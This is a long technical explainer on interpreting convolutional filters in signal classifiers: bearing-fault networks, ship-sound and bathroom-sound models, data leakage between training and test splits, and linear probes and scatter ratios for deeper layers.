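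The last picture uses t-SNE, which plots every test segment as a point on a plane and tries to keep segments with similar activations close together. The healthy segments already form a separate group after the first layer. In the second layer, the 0.014-inch inner-race and 0.021-inch outer-race faults form two concentric rings, and by the fourth layer a straight line could divide them. The early separation of the healthy segments is believable, but the rings deserve less weight because two-dimensional projections can distort distances and shapes. The picture describes whole layers, so it isn't evidence about any single filter.

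### Reading a first-layer filter in hertz

Before the ReLU, a filter is a linear operation. If its input is a sine wave, its output is a sine wave of the same frequency, only larger or smaller and shifted in time. The factor by which the filter enlarges or shrinks a wave of frequency f is its *frequency response*,

|H(f)| = |Σₖ wₖ e^(2πifk/fₛ)|,

where w₀, w₁ and so on are the weights and fₛ is the number of readings per second. A Fourier transform of the weights gives this value for every frequency at once. For the spike detector with weights −1, 2, −1 it works out as 2 − 2 cos(2πf/fₛ). At 12,000 readings per second, the response is 0 for a steady level, 2 at 3,000 Hz and 4 at 6,000 Hz, the highest frequency that this sampling rate can represent.

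Any signal is a sum of sine waves, and a linear filter acts on each one separately, so its frequency response determines how strongly it reacts to any signal. Engineers call a filter of this kind a *finite impulse response* (FIR) filter. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) counts a network with a single layer of learned FIR filters among the most interpretable trainable systems, and notes that interpretability falls as filters and layers are added. The filters in the first layer of an image network also have frequency responses, but there is no formula for the frequencies to expect in a photograph of a given object, such as a dog.

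For bearings there is such a formula. Each time a ball rolls over a pit in the outer race, it causes a small knock, and the number of knocks per second is

f₀ = (n fᵣ / 2)(1 − (d/D) cos α),

with n balls of diameter d on a circle of diameter D, a shaft that turns fᵣ times a second, and a contact angle α. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Study on the Interpretability of One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied it to the CWRU bearing, which has nine balls of 7.94 mm on a circle of 39.04 mm. At 29.95 turns per second and a contact angle of zero, the fault frequency is 107.36 Hz.

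WDCNN's first-layer filters are too short to pick out the rate of the knocks. Each filter spans 64 readings, or 5.3 milliseconds, while the knocks arrive 9.3 milliseconds apart, so a filter rarely covers more than one. It can separate only frequencies at least roughly 12,000/64, or 188 Hz, apart. It can detect the ringing of the metal after each knock, which has a much higher frequency and depends on the machine as well as the fault. If the network uses the rate of the knocks, it must recover that rate in later layers.

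### Where this reading fails

Suppose a first-layer filter passes the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1, … unchanged. A second-layer filter with weights ½, ½ averages neighbouring values, so on its own it would block this signal. But a ReLU between the two layers changes the signal to 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the second filter outputs a steady ½ and therefore responds to an input frequency at which its own frequency response is zero.

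The same thing happens with a damaged bearing. Let the metal ring at 3,000 Hz, with a strength that rises and falls 107 times a second:

x(t) = (1 + cos 2π107t) cos 2π3000t.

This signal contains waves of 2,893, 3,000 and 3,107 Hz and nothing at 107 Hz. If we treat the signal as continuous, the ReLU's output includes the term (1/π)(1 + cos 2π107t), which adds a 107 Hz wave. Vibration engineers produce this wave deliberately in envelope analysis. A second-layer filter tuned to 107 Hz would therefore respond to ringing at 3,000 Hz, and an analyst who read the filter's spectrum as a description of the input would underestimate the ringing frequency by a factor of almost 30.

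WDCNN also changes the apparent frequency of some tones before the ReLU. It moves each filter 16 readings at a time, which leaves only 750 values per second, enough to represent frequencies up to 375 Hz. A 3,100 Hz tone therefore appears in the feature map as a 100 Hz tone.

One way to study deeper filters is to measure their output instead of reading their weights. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) fed random noise into a trained network and computed the power spectrum at the output of chosen filters. The paper acknowledges that the result also reflects everything the earlier layers did to the noise. The spectrum describes the output frequencies, and the two examples above show that these can differ from the input frequencies.

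Wang and colleagues instead followed real signals through a deliberately simple network with one filter per layer and max pooling, without ReLU, as its only nonlinearity. The network had to tell a healthy bearing from one with an outer-race fault. To characterise the first filter, they padded its trained weights with zeros, took the Fourier transform, and used the frequency at its highest point as the filter's centre frequency. They set the bandwidth to half the sampling rate divided by the filter's length rather than measuring it. On CWRU data, the layers from the second onward had spectral peaks near 108 Hz and its multiples, close to the calculated fault frequency of 107.36 Hz, and the network classified every test segment correctly.

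These peaks show that the fault frequency reaches the later layers, but they are weaker evidence that training is the reason. As Wang and colleagues explain, max pooling over windows longer than one cycle of the ringing roughly traces the ringing's strength over time, so an untrained filter that let some ringing through could produce the same peaks. A sequel, *A feature extraction interpretability research of one-dimensional convolutional neural networks* (2026), develops the correspondence with classical spectral analysis. It also compares the filters' frequency responses before and after training, which is the right kind of comparison for judging what training contributed.

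Wang and colleagues also varied the depth of the network on recordings from their own rig, where the fault frequency was 61 Hz. Networks with four or five blocks of convolution and pooling reached 100 per cent accuracy, and one with six blocks reached 93.86 per cent. They attribute the drop to the frequency range of the last layers, which had shrunk below 61 Hz, and recommend ending with a range of one to three times the fault frequency. But the five-block network's output stopped at 40 Hz, and that network could still score 100 per cent, although its training was less stable. Shortening a signal folds high frequencies onto lower ones instead of deleting them, so the 61 Hz wave could reappear at 19 Hz. The sixth block may have lowered accuracy because it left the classifier with 12 numbers, compared with 108 in the four-block network.

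Some recent networks have frequencies built into their design. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 network that multiplies its filters by sine waves at the calculated fault frequencies. Finding those frequencies in the trained filters would therefore not show that the network had learned them. *SincDPNet* (2026), which recognises bathroom activities from raw sound, is less restrictive. Each first-layer filter must pass a single band of frequencies, but training chooses the band, so the analyst can list the filters directly in hertz. Its plots apply the basic inspection procedure to these filters, showing their mean activation by class. Sustained water sounds all activate nearly the same filters, while impulsive sounds and the basin tap each activate a separate group, and the network's mistakes follow the same pattern.

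### Comparing filter spectra with the classes

A filter's spectrum is evidence about class only if something connects its frequencies to the classes. In *Retrieving Filter Spectra in CNN for Explainable Sleep Stage Classification*, Goerttler, Wang and colleagues (2025) connected the two for a network that sorts 30-second recordings of sleepers' brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into sleep stages.

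They took the Fourier transform of every filter in the first layer and averaged the magnitudes to get one spectrum for the layer. Separately, and without using the network, they calculated how well each frequency distinguishes the sleep stages:

V(f) = (standard deviation of the class means at f) / (average standard deviation within a class at f).

This is similar to the standardised difference used to rank filters, but applies to frequencies instead of filters. If the network has learned to use the frequencies at which the classes differ, the layer's spectrum should resemble V.

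In two public datasets, with 10 and 20 sleepers, the curves for a frontal brain-wave channel were similar at low frequencies (the delta, theta and alpha bands) and diverged at higher ones. The curves matched best for brain waves, then eye movements, then muscle activity. Networks trained on a single channel ranked in roughly the same order by accuracy. Goerttler and colleagues infer that the shared filters had adapted to the most informative channels at the expense of the others.

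At high frequencies, the layer's spectrum was similar in both datasets, which they suggest may reflect wave shapes common to brain recordings. The similarity could also come from filtering, because they removed most of the signal above 40 Hz before training. Weights that act on frequencies missing from the input have little effect on the output, so training changes them little.

The comparison improves on looking at filter shapes because the data could have contradicted it. It is still coarse, since filters of 15 readings at 100 readings per second resolve frequencies only about 6.7 Hz apart at the finest time scale. The result is also averaged over the filters, so it describes the layer as a whole. Goerttler and colleagues trained the networks behind these spectra on each entire dataset, so the match may not hold for other sleepers.

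### Filters as templates

The weights of a first-layer filter can also be read as a waveform. Among all inputs with the same total energy, the sum Σ wₖxᵢ₊ₖ is largest for the input with exactly the same shape as the weights. Radio engineers use this property in the *matched filter*, which slides a known template along a noisy signal and uses the highest sum to decide whether the template is present. Farag (2022), in *Matched Filter Interpretation of CNN Classifiers with Application to HAR*, built a small network that works this way to recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. The convolution slides each filter along the signal, a pooling step keeps the maximum of each feature map, and the final layer classifies the activity from these maxima.

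Farag tested the interpretation on artificial data built from known waveforms. Each example was 128 readings long and contained one of a few 64-reading waveforms at a random position, with added noise. In one version of the network, Farag installed the waveforms as the filters and tied each filter to its own class. A second version learned its filters but kept the one-to-one ties, and a third learned everything freely. All of the more than 100 experiments reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training and validation data, so accuracy is not evidence that a freely trained network has learned templates. Farag also compared the learned weights with the waveforms. On three real activity datasets the average accuracy was 98 per cent, but the true templates are unknown, and a class may not have a single template.

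A waveform contains information that |H(f)| leaves out. A knock that starts suddenly and fades has the same |H(f)| as its mirror image in time, which grows and then stops, yet only the first resembles a struck bearing. Treating filters as templates also changes which summary of the activations to record. A feature map with one value of 6 and 127 zeros has a maximum of 6 and a mean of 0.05. In a network that passes on only the maximum, ranking filters by their mean activation could put an excellent detector near the bottom.

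### Segments, bearings and leakage

WDCNN has a perfect test score, but how strongly this suggests that its filters respond to faults depends on what the training and test splits have in common. The same caveat would apply if the same filters ranked highest on both splits, which an analyst would probably take as confirmation.

Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, explain that researchers using these data typically cut each recording into segments and split them at random between training and test sets. The test set then contains information that should appear only in the training set, a problem called *leakage*. Each recording lasts about ten seconds, long enough for fewer than 60 non-overlapping segments of 2,048 readings. Zhang and colleagues cut 660 overlapping training segments for each condition at each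 load, so most of these segments share readings with others.

Training the network at one motor load and testing it at another keeps each recording whole. Zhang and colleagues also ran this test and averaged 90 per cent. But Rosa and colleagues point out that the CWRU researchers reused the same damaged bearings at every load, and that the dataset has only one bearing for each combination of fault type, pit size and end of the motor. Among recordings from one end of the motor, the label "inner-race fault, 0.014 inches" therefore always refers to the same bearing. No split of WDCNN's ten-class data could show whether a filter responds to the fault or to the individual bearing.

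*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with artificial data for 48 bearings. Three features indicate a fault and have a mean of 1.5 on faulty bearings. Another 48 features each identify one bearing and have a mean of 8 on that bearing. All have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The fault features alone allow an accuracy of at most 90.3 per cent. Logistic regression exceeded this limit when the test set contained bearings from the training set, because it had memorised which bearings were faulty.

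If we apply their numbers to filters in a task like WDCNN's, where each class has one bearing, a filter that identifies the bearing has a standardised difference of 8, and one that detects the fault has 1.5. The bearing filter would rank first on both the training and test splits.

The same problem occurs with real data. Rosa and colleagues report an earlier study in which networks scored 95 per cent when the CWRU data were split by load, but 53 per cent when they were split by pit size, which puts different damaged bearings in the training and test sets. Part of such a drop could come from training on fewer kinds of bearing. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained models fixed and changed only the test set, and they attribute the resulting drop directly to leakage.

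They also retrained WDCNN to detect each type of fault independently, using separate bearings for training and testing. They scored it by how often it ranks a random example with a given fault above a random example without that fault, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On raw CWRU signals the average was 63 per cent, which is not far above guessing, though the task and the score both differ from those behind the original 100 per cent. On a dataset from the University of Ottawa, with 20 bearings recorded both healthy and damaged, the same design scored 91 per cent, so the architecture can generalise to new bearings when the data are varied enough.

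The practice persists. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing-diagnosis papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain how it split the data. All 18 reported accuracies above 94 per cent.

A network may learn the sound of the test rig instead of the fault. In *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues (2021) trained two networks on CWRU spectrograms, images of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. They then altered the test images. Accuracy barely changed when they replaced each frequency's strength with its average over time, which removes the rhythm of the knocks. It collapsed when they gave every frequency the same total energy, which keeps the rhythm but removes the rig's resonances. One of the networks also classified random noise as a 0.021-inch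 outer-race fault with high confidence. These were 2D networks, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to WDCNN, but it is consistent with ringing being what WDCNN's short first-layer filters can detect.

The remedy is to keep together everything that comes from one source. Which source to use depends on where the network has to work:

| Data divided by | Differs between training and test | Shared by training and test |
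|---|---|---|
| Segment | Moment in the recording | Recording, load, bearing, machine |
| Load or speed | Operating condition | Bearing, machine |
| Bearing | Bearing | Machine |
| Machine | Machine and bearing | Types of fault |

Sleep or activity data should likewise be divided by person, with all of one person's segments in the same split. Dividing by bearing is the minimum for a network used in a factory that replaces worn bearings, and a network meant for other factories needs to be tested on other machines. Vieira and colleagues warn that leakage can remain even then, for example if every recording of a fault contains interference that the healthy recordings lack.

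Filter rankings need the same treatment, with one average activation per bearing instead of hundreds of segments. For each end of the CWRU motor, there are only three bearings with inner-race faults and three with outer-race faults, one for each pit size WDCNN uses. If a filter is unrelated to fault type, its three inner-race averages will all exceed its three outer-race averages by chance one time in 20. Among 16 such filters, that gives an average of 0.8 false discoveries. With five bearings of each type, as in the Ottawa data, the chance is one in 252 and the average falls to 0.06.

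## A ship-sound classifier recorded at different distances

A bearing on a test rig stays at a fixed distance from its sensor, but ships pass an underwater microphone at different distances, on different days and in different weather, all of which affect the recorded sound. A ranking of filters can therefore change between sets of recordings even when the network stays the same.

In *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks*, Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik (2025) describe CATFISH, a network that sorts one-second underwater recordings into tugs, tankers, cargo ships, passenger ships and background noise. They compared how its 96 first-layer filters respond to tugs and to background in three sets of recordings, with the ships farther away in each successive set. About 60 filters distinguished tugs from background in the first set, and only about 10 in the last. They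 interpret this drop as the model adapting to distance, but their plots are better evidence about the sound than about the filters.

### Gabor filters

A *Gabor filter* is a short wave that swells and then fades:

g(t) = e^(−t²/2σ²) cos(2πf₀t).

The frequency f₀ sets which pitch the filter responds to, and σ sets how long the wave lasts. Training adjusts only these two numbers, instead of a separate weight for every reading the filter covers. *Improving Underwater Acoustic Classification Through Learnable Gabor Filter Convolution and Attention Mechanisms* (Domingos, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2025) explains that the frequency response of such a filter is a bell curve (a Gaussian), so the filter passes one band of frequencies.

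The standard deviation of that bell curve is 1/(2πσ), which is 32 Hz for a filter with σ = 5 milliseconds and 159 Hz for one with σ = 1 millisecond. A filter therefore cannot be precise in both time and frequency. *LEAF* (2021), which introduced the type of front end that CATFISH builds on, uses Gabor filters because they give the best possible trade-off between the two.

CATFISH applies its filters to the raw waveform, then smooths each filter's output over time, compresses it with a logarithm and normalises it. A standard image network classifies the resulting grid, which has a row for each filter and a column for each time step. An optional branch adds five measurements of the water: conductivity, temperature, depth, salinity and the speed of sound.

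### Tug minus background

Elsborg and colleagues focused on tugs and background because an earlier classifier often confused them. It had labelled 14 per cent of background clips as tugs, compared with 2.2 per cent for CATFISH. For each filter c, they averaged the activation over time and over all clips of a class, and subtracted one class mean from the other:

Δ_c = ā_c(tug) − ā_c.

They also plotted the difference at each moment in the clip, with filters on one axis and time on the other. Averaging this plot over time gives Δ_c again. The time axis probably adds little, since the clips are not aligned.

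The filters are numbered from 0 to 95 in order of increasing centre frequency. The table gives the approximate range of filters that distinguished tugs from background, and CATFISH's accuracy on all five classes.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship within | 2 km | 3 km | 4 km |
| No other ship within | 4 km | 5 km | 6 km |
| Filters that distinguish tug from background | 0–60 | 0–45 | 0–10 |
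| Accuracy, trained on that scenario | 97.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy, trained on all three | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.0% |

On the three scenarios combined, CATFISH scored 96.6 per cent, compared with 84.1 per cent for the earlier classifier.

Δ_c is a difference between raw class means, so it ignores variation within each class. It may also partly reflect the separate gain that CATFISH learns for each filter. Elsborg and colleagues number the filters without giving their frequencies in hertz, so the ranges are hard to compare with the known sounds of engines and propellers.

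*Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (Soti, Sone and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison in hertz. It used Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's feature maps by how strongly the class score depends on them, to find the frequencies that influenced the output of a small model for classifying ships. These were in the lower-to-middle range for tugs and very low for passenger ships. CATFISH's strongest tug responses in scenario 1 were in filters 10 to 30, which seems consistent with the tug result. However, both sets of recordings come from hydrophones in the Strait of Georgia, off Vancouver, so they could share local peculiarities.

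### Why the range shrinks

Elsborg and colleagues write that the model "adaptively contracts its focus" to the lowest filters as ships get farther away, but the plots cannot show this. They use only the filterbank's output, and the trained filters are the same for every clip, so any shift of focus would have to happen later in the network.

The frequency range would shrink even if distance weakened every frequency equally. Suppose that at 2 km a tug is louder than the background by 20 decibels in a low band, 10 in a middle band and 4 in a high band. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, doubling the distance lowers the tug's level by 6 decibels at every frequency. At 4 km the margins are 14, 4 and −2 decibels, so the tug is quieter than the background in the high band. Seawater also absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, which narrows the range further. An untrained filterbank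 would show the same effect.

An untrained filterbank might be very similar to the trained one. *What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* (2024) compared 40 Gabor filters before and after training on three tasks and concluded that learning did not seem to improve them. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, tried several starting positions for the filters on speech detection and bird identification, and found that the filters stayed close to them. CATFISH may be different, but Elsborg and colleagues did not report the same plots for its initial filters or train it with its filters fixed. The earlier classifier differed in more than its filters, so CATFISH's gain of 12.5 percentage points over it does not measure the effect of learning the filters.

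The paper also does not state whether the three plots come from one trained filterbank or from three. If there were three, filter 30 could have a different centre frequency in each. This would be less of a problem if the filters moved as little as Anderson and colleagues found, but the filters would then also be less "learned".

The accuracies also suggest that the shrinking range is a poor guide to what the network uses. The network trained on all three scenarios scored 96.0 per cent on both the first and the third, although the range of useful filters shrank from about 60 to about 10. A few low filters may be enough, or the network may use information that the class means leave out, such as how activity in different filters varies together. The accuracies also cover all five classes, and filters that no longer separate tugs from background may still separate tugs from tankers.

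### What else differs between the recordings

The scenarios differ in more than distance. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) reports that they contain 25, 34 and 31 individual tugs, so the averages partly depend on which tugs happened to pass. The background clips also differ, because a recording counts as background only if no ship is within 4, 5 or 6 km, depending on the scenario.

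The distances are uncertain. Elsborg and colleagues describe scenario 3 as containing ships anywhere within 4 km, in which case a tug 1 km away could appear in all three scenarios. But according to a reply to a user's question on the dataset's page, *VTUAD*, the ships are between the two radii, so scenario 3 would contain only ships 4 to 6 km away. The second reading would make the scenarios much more distinct.

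Whether a classifier labels a ship correctly can depend more on the individual ship than on its distance. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a ship classifier would get a clip right, using only facts about the ship and the recording. Always guessing "right" was correct 61.7 per cent of the time. Using the distance raised this to 61.8 per cent, and using both the distance and the ship's identity raised it to 78.3 per cent. All of these ships were within 2 km, so distance could matter more over the wider range of the CATFISH recordings.

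Domingos and colleagues divided each recording of a passing ship into five consecutive parts, then trained a network on one part and tested it on another. The score fell by up to 14 points as the parts got further apart, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 100. They attribute the fall to the ship's changing distance from the microphone. Because the ships were the same in training and testing, this is stronger evidence for an effect of distance than a comparison between different groups of ships, although a ship's speed and direction can also change as it passes. The experiment measured classification, so it does not show which filters were affected.

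CATFISH's high accuracy is also weak evidence that its filters recognise types of ship, because the test set may have included ships from the training set. Hashemi and colleagues report that the dataset's published split appears to divide one-second clips at random. They trained a Swin transformer, a standard image network, on scenario 3. With a random split, it scored 82 or 89 per cent, depending on how they converted the sound to an image. When they kept all the clips of each ship, and all the background clips from each day, in the same part of the split, it scored 35 or 42 per cent. Guessing among five equally common classes would give 20 per cent.

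The water measurements could make this problem worse. In a version of CATFISH with simpler pooling, adding them raised accuracy on the combined scenarios from 91.6 to 96.3 per cent. Elsborg and colleagues suggest that the measurements help the network account for how water distorts sound. But temperature and salinity change slowly, so clips from one ship's passage will have nearly the same values. If some of those clips are in the training set and others are in the test set, the network could identify the passage from these values and output the ship type it learned for that passage in training.

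### When the background differs between classes

A tug clip contains the tug's sound and whatever else was audible at the time. If the two are unrelated, their average energies add. Let S be the average energy that tugs contribute to a filter's band, N₁ the energy of the other sounds in the tug clips, and N₂ the energy in the background clips. Before the logarithm, the difference between the class means is

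(S + N₁) − N₂ = S + (N₁ − N₂).

The second term is zero only if the surrounding noise is equally strong in both classes. Suppose S is 0.2 and the tug recordings come from windier days, so N₁ is 1.5 and N₂ is 1.0. The difference is 0.7, and 0.5 of it is due to the weather.

This could also explain why filters 0 to 10 distinguished tugs from background in every scenario. Elsborg and colleagues conclude that these filters detect sounds that survive over long distances, which is plausible because engines and propellers produce steady low-frequency noise. However, a difference in the weather would also persist at every distance, because it does not come from the ship. In the example, doubling the distance would cut S to a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.05, but the total difference would only fall from 0.7 to 0.55. An analyst could easily mistake the remaining difference for a robust sign of a tug.

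Elsborg and colleagues chose their dataset partly to avoid a more severe version of this problem. In DeepShip, another collection of ship recordings, the background class came from a separate source, so a network could separate ships from background by recognising the source. In the dataset they chose, both came from one source. This makes differences in equipment less likely, but the tug and background clips were still recorded at different times.

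### Household sounds

*SincDPNet*, the bathroom-sound network whose filters can be listed in hertz, shows how far class averages can explain a network's mistakes. The smallest version has 25 filters and seven classes, and was tested on recordings from a bathroom that was not in the training data. It often confuses water sounds that activate nearly the same filters; for example, it labels 23.6 per cent of flushes as the bathroom tap.

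Other mistakes do not fit this pattern. The basin tap has its own group of filters, yet the network recognises only 8.2 per cent of basin-tap clips, labelling 55.7 per cent as the bathroom tap and 23.0 per cent as the shower. The later layers evidently make little use of the difference in filters. A larger version of the network, with 59 filters and more capacity in its later layers, recognised 85.2 per cent of basin-tap clips from the same room.

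The network also labels 67.7 per cent of door sounds as a walker or crutch, but only 1.0 per cent of walker and crutch sounds as a door. Overlap between two average profiles is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry. *SincDPNet* suggests that timing is the cause, because a walker makes a series of knocks and any one of them can sound like a door.

The paper compared how much each pair of classes overlapped in hand-crafted features of the sound with how often the network confused them. The rank correlation was 0.39, which supports only a loose match. This calculation did not use the filters' activations, so the evidence that those activations resemble the network's mistakes comes from looking at the plots.

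As with CATFISH, the activation profiles may describe the sounds more than what the filters learned. Freezing the filters from the start of training lowered the network's macro-F1, an average score that gives every class equal weight, from 0.651 to 0.644. Replacing the band-pass filters with ordinary convolutional filters lowered it to 0.615. Both drops are smaller than the variation between repeated training runs, which was about 0.05.

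### Trains and wind, coughs and dogs

Another way to test a ranking is to repeat it on a dataset that other people recorded. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) did this for a general-purpose audio model in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* The model is a transformer and has no convolutional filters of the kind described above, so it is useful only as a comparison. It has 12 layers of 3,072 units each.

For every unit, the researchers measured the proportion of clips in each class that produced a positive activation. They discarded the least active 5 per cent of units, then kept the 1 or 2 per cent with the lowest entropy over classes, which were the most class-specific. They assigned each of these units to a class if its activation rate for that class was in the top 5 per cent. On two collections of everyday sounds, ESC-50 and GISE-51, this gave each class an average of about 40 units.

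They then compared the lists for the two collections, dividing the number of units in both lists by the number in at least one. If two lists of 40 have 10 units in common, the overlap is 10/70, or 14 per cent. If the units followed the classes, the "train" list from one collection should overlap most with the "train" list from the other.

For some classes, such as "toilet flush" and "laughter", the overlap between matching labels was relatively high. But "train" overlapped more with "wind", and "cough" overlapped more with "dog". Kawamura and colleagues suggest that train recordings often contain wind noise, and that some coughs sound like barks. If so, the units shared by "train" and "wind" would be responding to a recording condition that accompanies trains, while those shared by "cough" and "dog" would be responding to the cough itself without distinguishing it from a bark. The overlaps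 cannot confirm either explanation, because they do not show which part of a recording activated the shared units.

They also tested whether the model's classifications depended on class-specific units. In recordings of acted emotions, they set to zero the 22 units shared by anger and happiness. Accuracy fell for both classes and changed little for the others. Zeroing 22 random units had smaller, scattered effects.

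Kawamura and colleagues got a different result for music when they silenced 26 units shared by classical music and jazz, both of which the model had been classifying perfectly. They report that classification of country and pop improved, while silencing random units made no difference. This shows that the 26 units affected the classifications, but not that the model needed them to recognise classical music or jazz. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model had relied on these units too heavily.

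Random units are also an imperfect control because the selection favours units that are often active, so silencing the selected units removes more activity than silencing typical ones would. Random units with similar activation rates would be a fairer comparison. The researchers did not silence the "train" units. Even if doing so had lowered accuracy on trains, it would not have shown whether those units detect trains or wind, because a model that recognises trains by the wind would also get worse without its wind detectors.

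### Separating the class from the recording conditions

Class means alone cannot distinguish a filter that follows trains from one that follows wind. Suppose that 90 per cent of train clips are windy, compared with 10 per cent of other clips. The table gives the average activations of two invented filters:

| Clips | Filter that follows trains | Filter that follows wind |
|---|---|---|
| Trains, windy | 0.9 | 1 |
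| Trains, calm | 0.9 | 0 |
| Other sounds, windy | 0.1 | 1 |
| Other sounds, calm | 0.1 | 0 |
| All trains | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All other sounds | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both filters have a selectivity index of 0.8 and would keep it on any new data split with the same proportion of windy clips. To tell the filters apart, the analyst has to compare trains with other sounds in the same weather, where only the first filter still separates trains from the other sounds.

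The analyst could compare each tug with background recorded by the same microphone shortly before the tug arrived or after it left, which keeps the weather and the water nearly constant. As with bearings, each tug should count once, no matter how many clips it appears in. The analyst could study distance by following the same tugs as they approach and leave, using a single filterbank throughout.

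Where suitable recordings do not exist, the analyst can make them, because sounds mix by addition. For CATFISH, the analyst would take clear recordings of nearby tugs, make them quieter to imitate distance, and add them to background clips. Comparing each background clip with and without the tug makes N₁ and N₂ equal, so any remaining difference in energy comes from the added recording. If the range of useful filters shrinks as it did before, distance is enough to explain the shrinkage. Running the same clips through the initial filters would then show whether training contributed.

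Mixing can also test whether a sound affects the audio model's decisions. If adding wind to recordings of dogs makes the model more likely to classify them as trains, then wind contributes to its train classifications. The analyst could then turn off the suspected wind units and check whether the effect disappears.

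## Whether deeper layers separate the classes better

Most of the evidence about bearings and ships came from first-layer filters. But papers that plot feature maps usually cover the whole network, and often conclude that later layers correspond more closely to the classes. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, a typical example, uses a network with eight convolutional layers to sort cross-sectional scans of the retina into three kinds of disease and a normal class, and displays 16 feature maps from each layer. The paper describes edges and tissue boundaries in layers 1 and 2, textures and rounded shapes in layers 3 and 4, more localised responses in layers 5 and 6, and sparse, "high-level" responses in layers 7 and 8.

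This may be a fair description of how the maps look, but it does not show that the classes are better separated. With only one map per filter, a sparse, localised response could come from a blood vessel that looks the same in healthy and diseased eyes. The sample is also uneven, because 16 maps per layer cover half of the 32 filters in the first layer but only a sixteenth of the 256 in the last.

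Some of the progression would appear without any training. Pooling shrinks the maps from 224 × 224 values in the first two layers to 28 × 28 in the last two, and the area of the scan that affects each value grows from 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer to 68 × 68 in the last. Both changes make the deeper maps look coarser.

### Why a deeper layer cannot add information

In an ordinary network, each layer computes its output from the layer below and nothing else. Let Y be the class, X the input, and H₁ and H₂ the activations of the first two layers. The *data-processing inequality* is then

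I(Y; H₂) ≤ I(Y; H₁) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information. The reason is simple. H₁ completely determines H₂, so someone who knows both learns no more about the class than someone who knows only H₁. Someone who knows only H₂ cannot learn more than someone who knows both.

A deep layer never contains more information about the class than the raw image does, yet classes are usually easier to predict from deep layers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) explain this by distinguishing the amount of information from how easy it is to use. They compare a picture of a lion with the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the picture.

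In an invented example of this difference, classes A and B are equally common, and the input is a single number x. In class A, x is −1 or 1 equally often, and in class B it is always 0. The first layer has two filters, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the second layer adds their outputs.

| | Input | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | −1 or 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 |
| Class B | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
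| Information about the class | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Best accuracy of a linear rule | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The input x already determines the class. But class A lies on both sides of class B, so no single threshold on x separates them, and the best threshold is right 75 per cent of the time. After the first layer, a rule that assigns an input to A when the layer's outputs sum to more than 0.5 is always right.

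Layers can also lose information. If the first layer had only the filter ReLU(x), the inputs −1 and 0 would both become 0. The information about the class would fall to 0.31 bits, and no later layer could recover the lost information.

### Linear probes

A linear probe measures how easily a linear rule can read the class from a layer. If h is the list of the layer's activations, the probe's class probabilities are

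p = softmax(Wh + b),

where W and b are the probe's own weights and biases. The analyst trains these on labelled examples and leaves the network unchanged.

Alain and Bengio attached probes to the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a residual network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They reduced each feature map to its average and measured the probes' errors on validation images.

| Blocks | Filters in each block's output | Probe error, first to last block in the group |
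|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The error fell almost continuously with depth, but comparisons between groups are biased towards the deep layers. Their probes have up to eight times as many inputs, and averaging removes more information from the early layers, whose larger maps record the positions of responses more finely. Comparisons within a group avoid both problems. In blocks 8 to 13, the error fell by 26 percentage points while the number of filters and the size of the maps stayed the same, which is good evidence that the classes became easier to separate.

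A probe trained on the raw images had an error of 99 per cent, but this is a poor baseline. If Alain and Bengio averaged the images in the same way, the probe received only the mean red, green and blue values of each image.

Deeper layers can separate the classes better even without training. Alain and Bengio also probed a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error on test images fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Probing only the trained network would not show how much of the improvement came from learning.

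Depth does not always help, either. Another experiment used a network of 128 layers with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes detected no useful signal passing through the skipped half.

### Spread within and between classes

A second measure requires no classifier. The *scatter ratio* compares how far activations lie from their own class mean with how far the class means lie from each other:

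D = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B).

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and the trace, Tr, adds up the variances of all the filters. A smaller D means tighter, better-separated classes. For example, if a filter outputs 1 or 3 on class A and 5 or 7 on class B, the variance within each class is 1. The class means, 2 and 6, each lie 2 from the overall mean, so the variance between classes is 4 and D is 0.25.

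The scatter ratio and a probe can lead to different conclusions about how well a layer separates the classes. In the three-stage example above, both classes have a mean of 0 at the input, so D is infinite even though the input identifies the class. After the first layer, a linear rule already separates the classes perfectly, but D is still 2. D falls to 0 after the second layer.

The ratio also counts variation that a classifier could ignore. Suppose the layer has another filter that tracks image brightness, with a variance of 100 and the same mean in both classes. D rises from 0.25 to 101/4, or about 25, but a probe can give this filter a weight of zero and do just as well. For the same reason, rescaling one filter can change D without changing the network's predictions.

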